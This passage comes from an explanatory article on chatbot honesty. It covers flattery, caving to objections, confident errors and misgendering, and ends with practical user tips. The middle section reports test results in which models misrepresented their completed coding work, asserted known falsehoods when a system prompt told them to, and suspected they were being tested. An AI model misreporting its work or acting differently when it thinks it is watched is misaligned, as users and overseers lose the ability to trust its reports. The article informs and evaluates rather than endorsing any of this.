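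One partial fix is to penalise the model, after a failed puzzle attempt, for drifting from its starting behaviour. This made the rate of admissions much more consistent between runs. The smallest models solved fewer puzzles as a result, while models with 7 billion parameters solved slightly more. The models were small and the tasks narrow, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading chatbots.

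Admitting an error also doesn't guarantee a better answer next time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to match answers to authors of different ages. At the end of each of 603 sessions, the researchers revealed the correct match and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the test in only 4 sessions. One model often described its reasoning as stereotyping. The researchers didn't give the models another case in the same conversation, so nobody knows whether these explanations would have improved the next answer.

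### What developers ask for and what their tests find

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that forbid much of this behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave. Under the February 2025 version, as listed by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models should not lie or flatter users, and should avoid factual errors. They should also express uncertainty, but this is only a guideline, the lowest rank of rule, which context can override. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's aim of making models a "firm sounding board" instead of a source of praise, and a model that caves whenever a user objects doesn't meet that aim.

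Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out what Anthropic calls high standards of honesty. According to the parts quoted in *Model Integrity and Character* (meaningalignment), Claude should be truthful, sincerely asserting only what it believes to be true, and calibrated, with uncertainty that fits the evidence and sound reasoning. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (thezvi) quotes the reason given for the emphasis on honesty, which is that people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as AIs become more capable and influential.

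This definition depends on what the model believes, so a model that sincerely gives a wrong date isn't being untruthful, though it may be badly calibrated. Rules against lying therefore don't cover the most common kind of confident error, and reducing it depends mostly on the rules about uncertainty.

Developers' own tests show that newer models misreport their work less often. On coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke this and left out the standard instructions that discourage it, so the comparison between the models is more informative than their individual rates. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of tests, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 belongs to a less capable class of model, so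 the drop may exaggerate the progress between generations.

Models have more room to improve on tests of pushback. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview responded honestly to 80% of questions that contained a false premise. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 76%, and Mashable gives 77.2% for Opus 4.7. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports less flattery and fewer hallucinations than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies that discourage or lecture the user. Training against agreement may have made the model too negative in some cases.

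Some results have also got worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, although it was less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. When a system prompt told it to assert something it knew was false, it complied more often if it judged the claim to be fairly harmless. This is hard to reconcile with the constitution's standard of truthfulness. On factual questions without search, it gave more right answers than Mythos 5 but also more wrong ones, the same pattern as in Fable 5.1's results on AA-Omniscience.

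Good results in these tests may not predict behaviour in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI partly avoids the problem by testing models on real conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported.

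### What can a user do?

The best-supported way to reduce gender switching is to state each person's pronouns in the text, since the models in ProText seldom changed a stated "he" or "she". This works less well for "they" and neopronouns, and when people with different pronouns appear nearby. *MisgenderMender* (2024) has a longer prompt that users could copy to correct a text. It gives the model the person's name, pronouns, preferred gendered terms and any name they no longer use, then asks it to correct a sentence with as few changes as possible. Leading chatbots have not been tested on whether one line of pronouns at the start of a long chat still works many replies later.

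A user can check a doubtful claim by asking about it in a fresh conversation. When researchers did this with GPT-4, it rejected most of the false claims it had made to support its answers. A specific question, such as "When did the Glasgow Coma Scale first appear?", works better than repeating the original request, which can produce the same mistake. It also helps to leave out the suspected answer, which could sway the model. Even if both conversations give the same answer, it could still be wrong.

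Giving a reason with an objection is a sensible way to correct errors, but it is largely untested. Arguments for wrong answers often worked in *Who Flips?*, so a chatbot giving way to an argument doesn't show that the argument is right. Users who aren't sure they are right may do better to ask the model to compare both answers than to argue for one, though this is also untested.

There is better evidence for allowing a full reply after "Are you sure?", which helped Lee's small Qwen models correct more of their errors. It hasn't been tested on chatbots that reason before their first answer. The only evidence for instructing a model to quote a puzzle's premises before solving it is a single conversation.

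A user can also state in the prompt how answers will be scored, for example 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong one. *I-CALM* (2026) studies prompts of this kind, which need no access to the model's internals. Such prompts can help only as far as the model can distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones.

When an answer matters, it is safest to check it outside the chat, for example by comparing a summary with the original document or looking up a date in a reliable source. Asking the chatbot for citations is no substitute, because the request can lead it to invent them, as Naboulsi found. A link or citation helps only if the user opens the source and finds the claim there.
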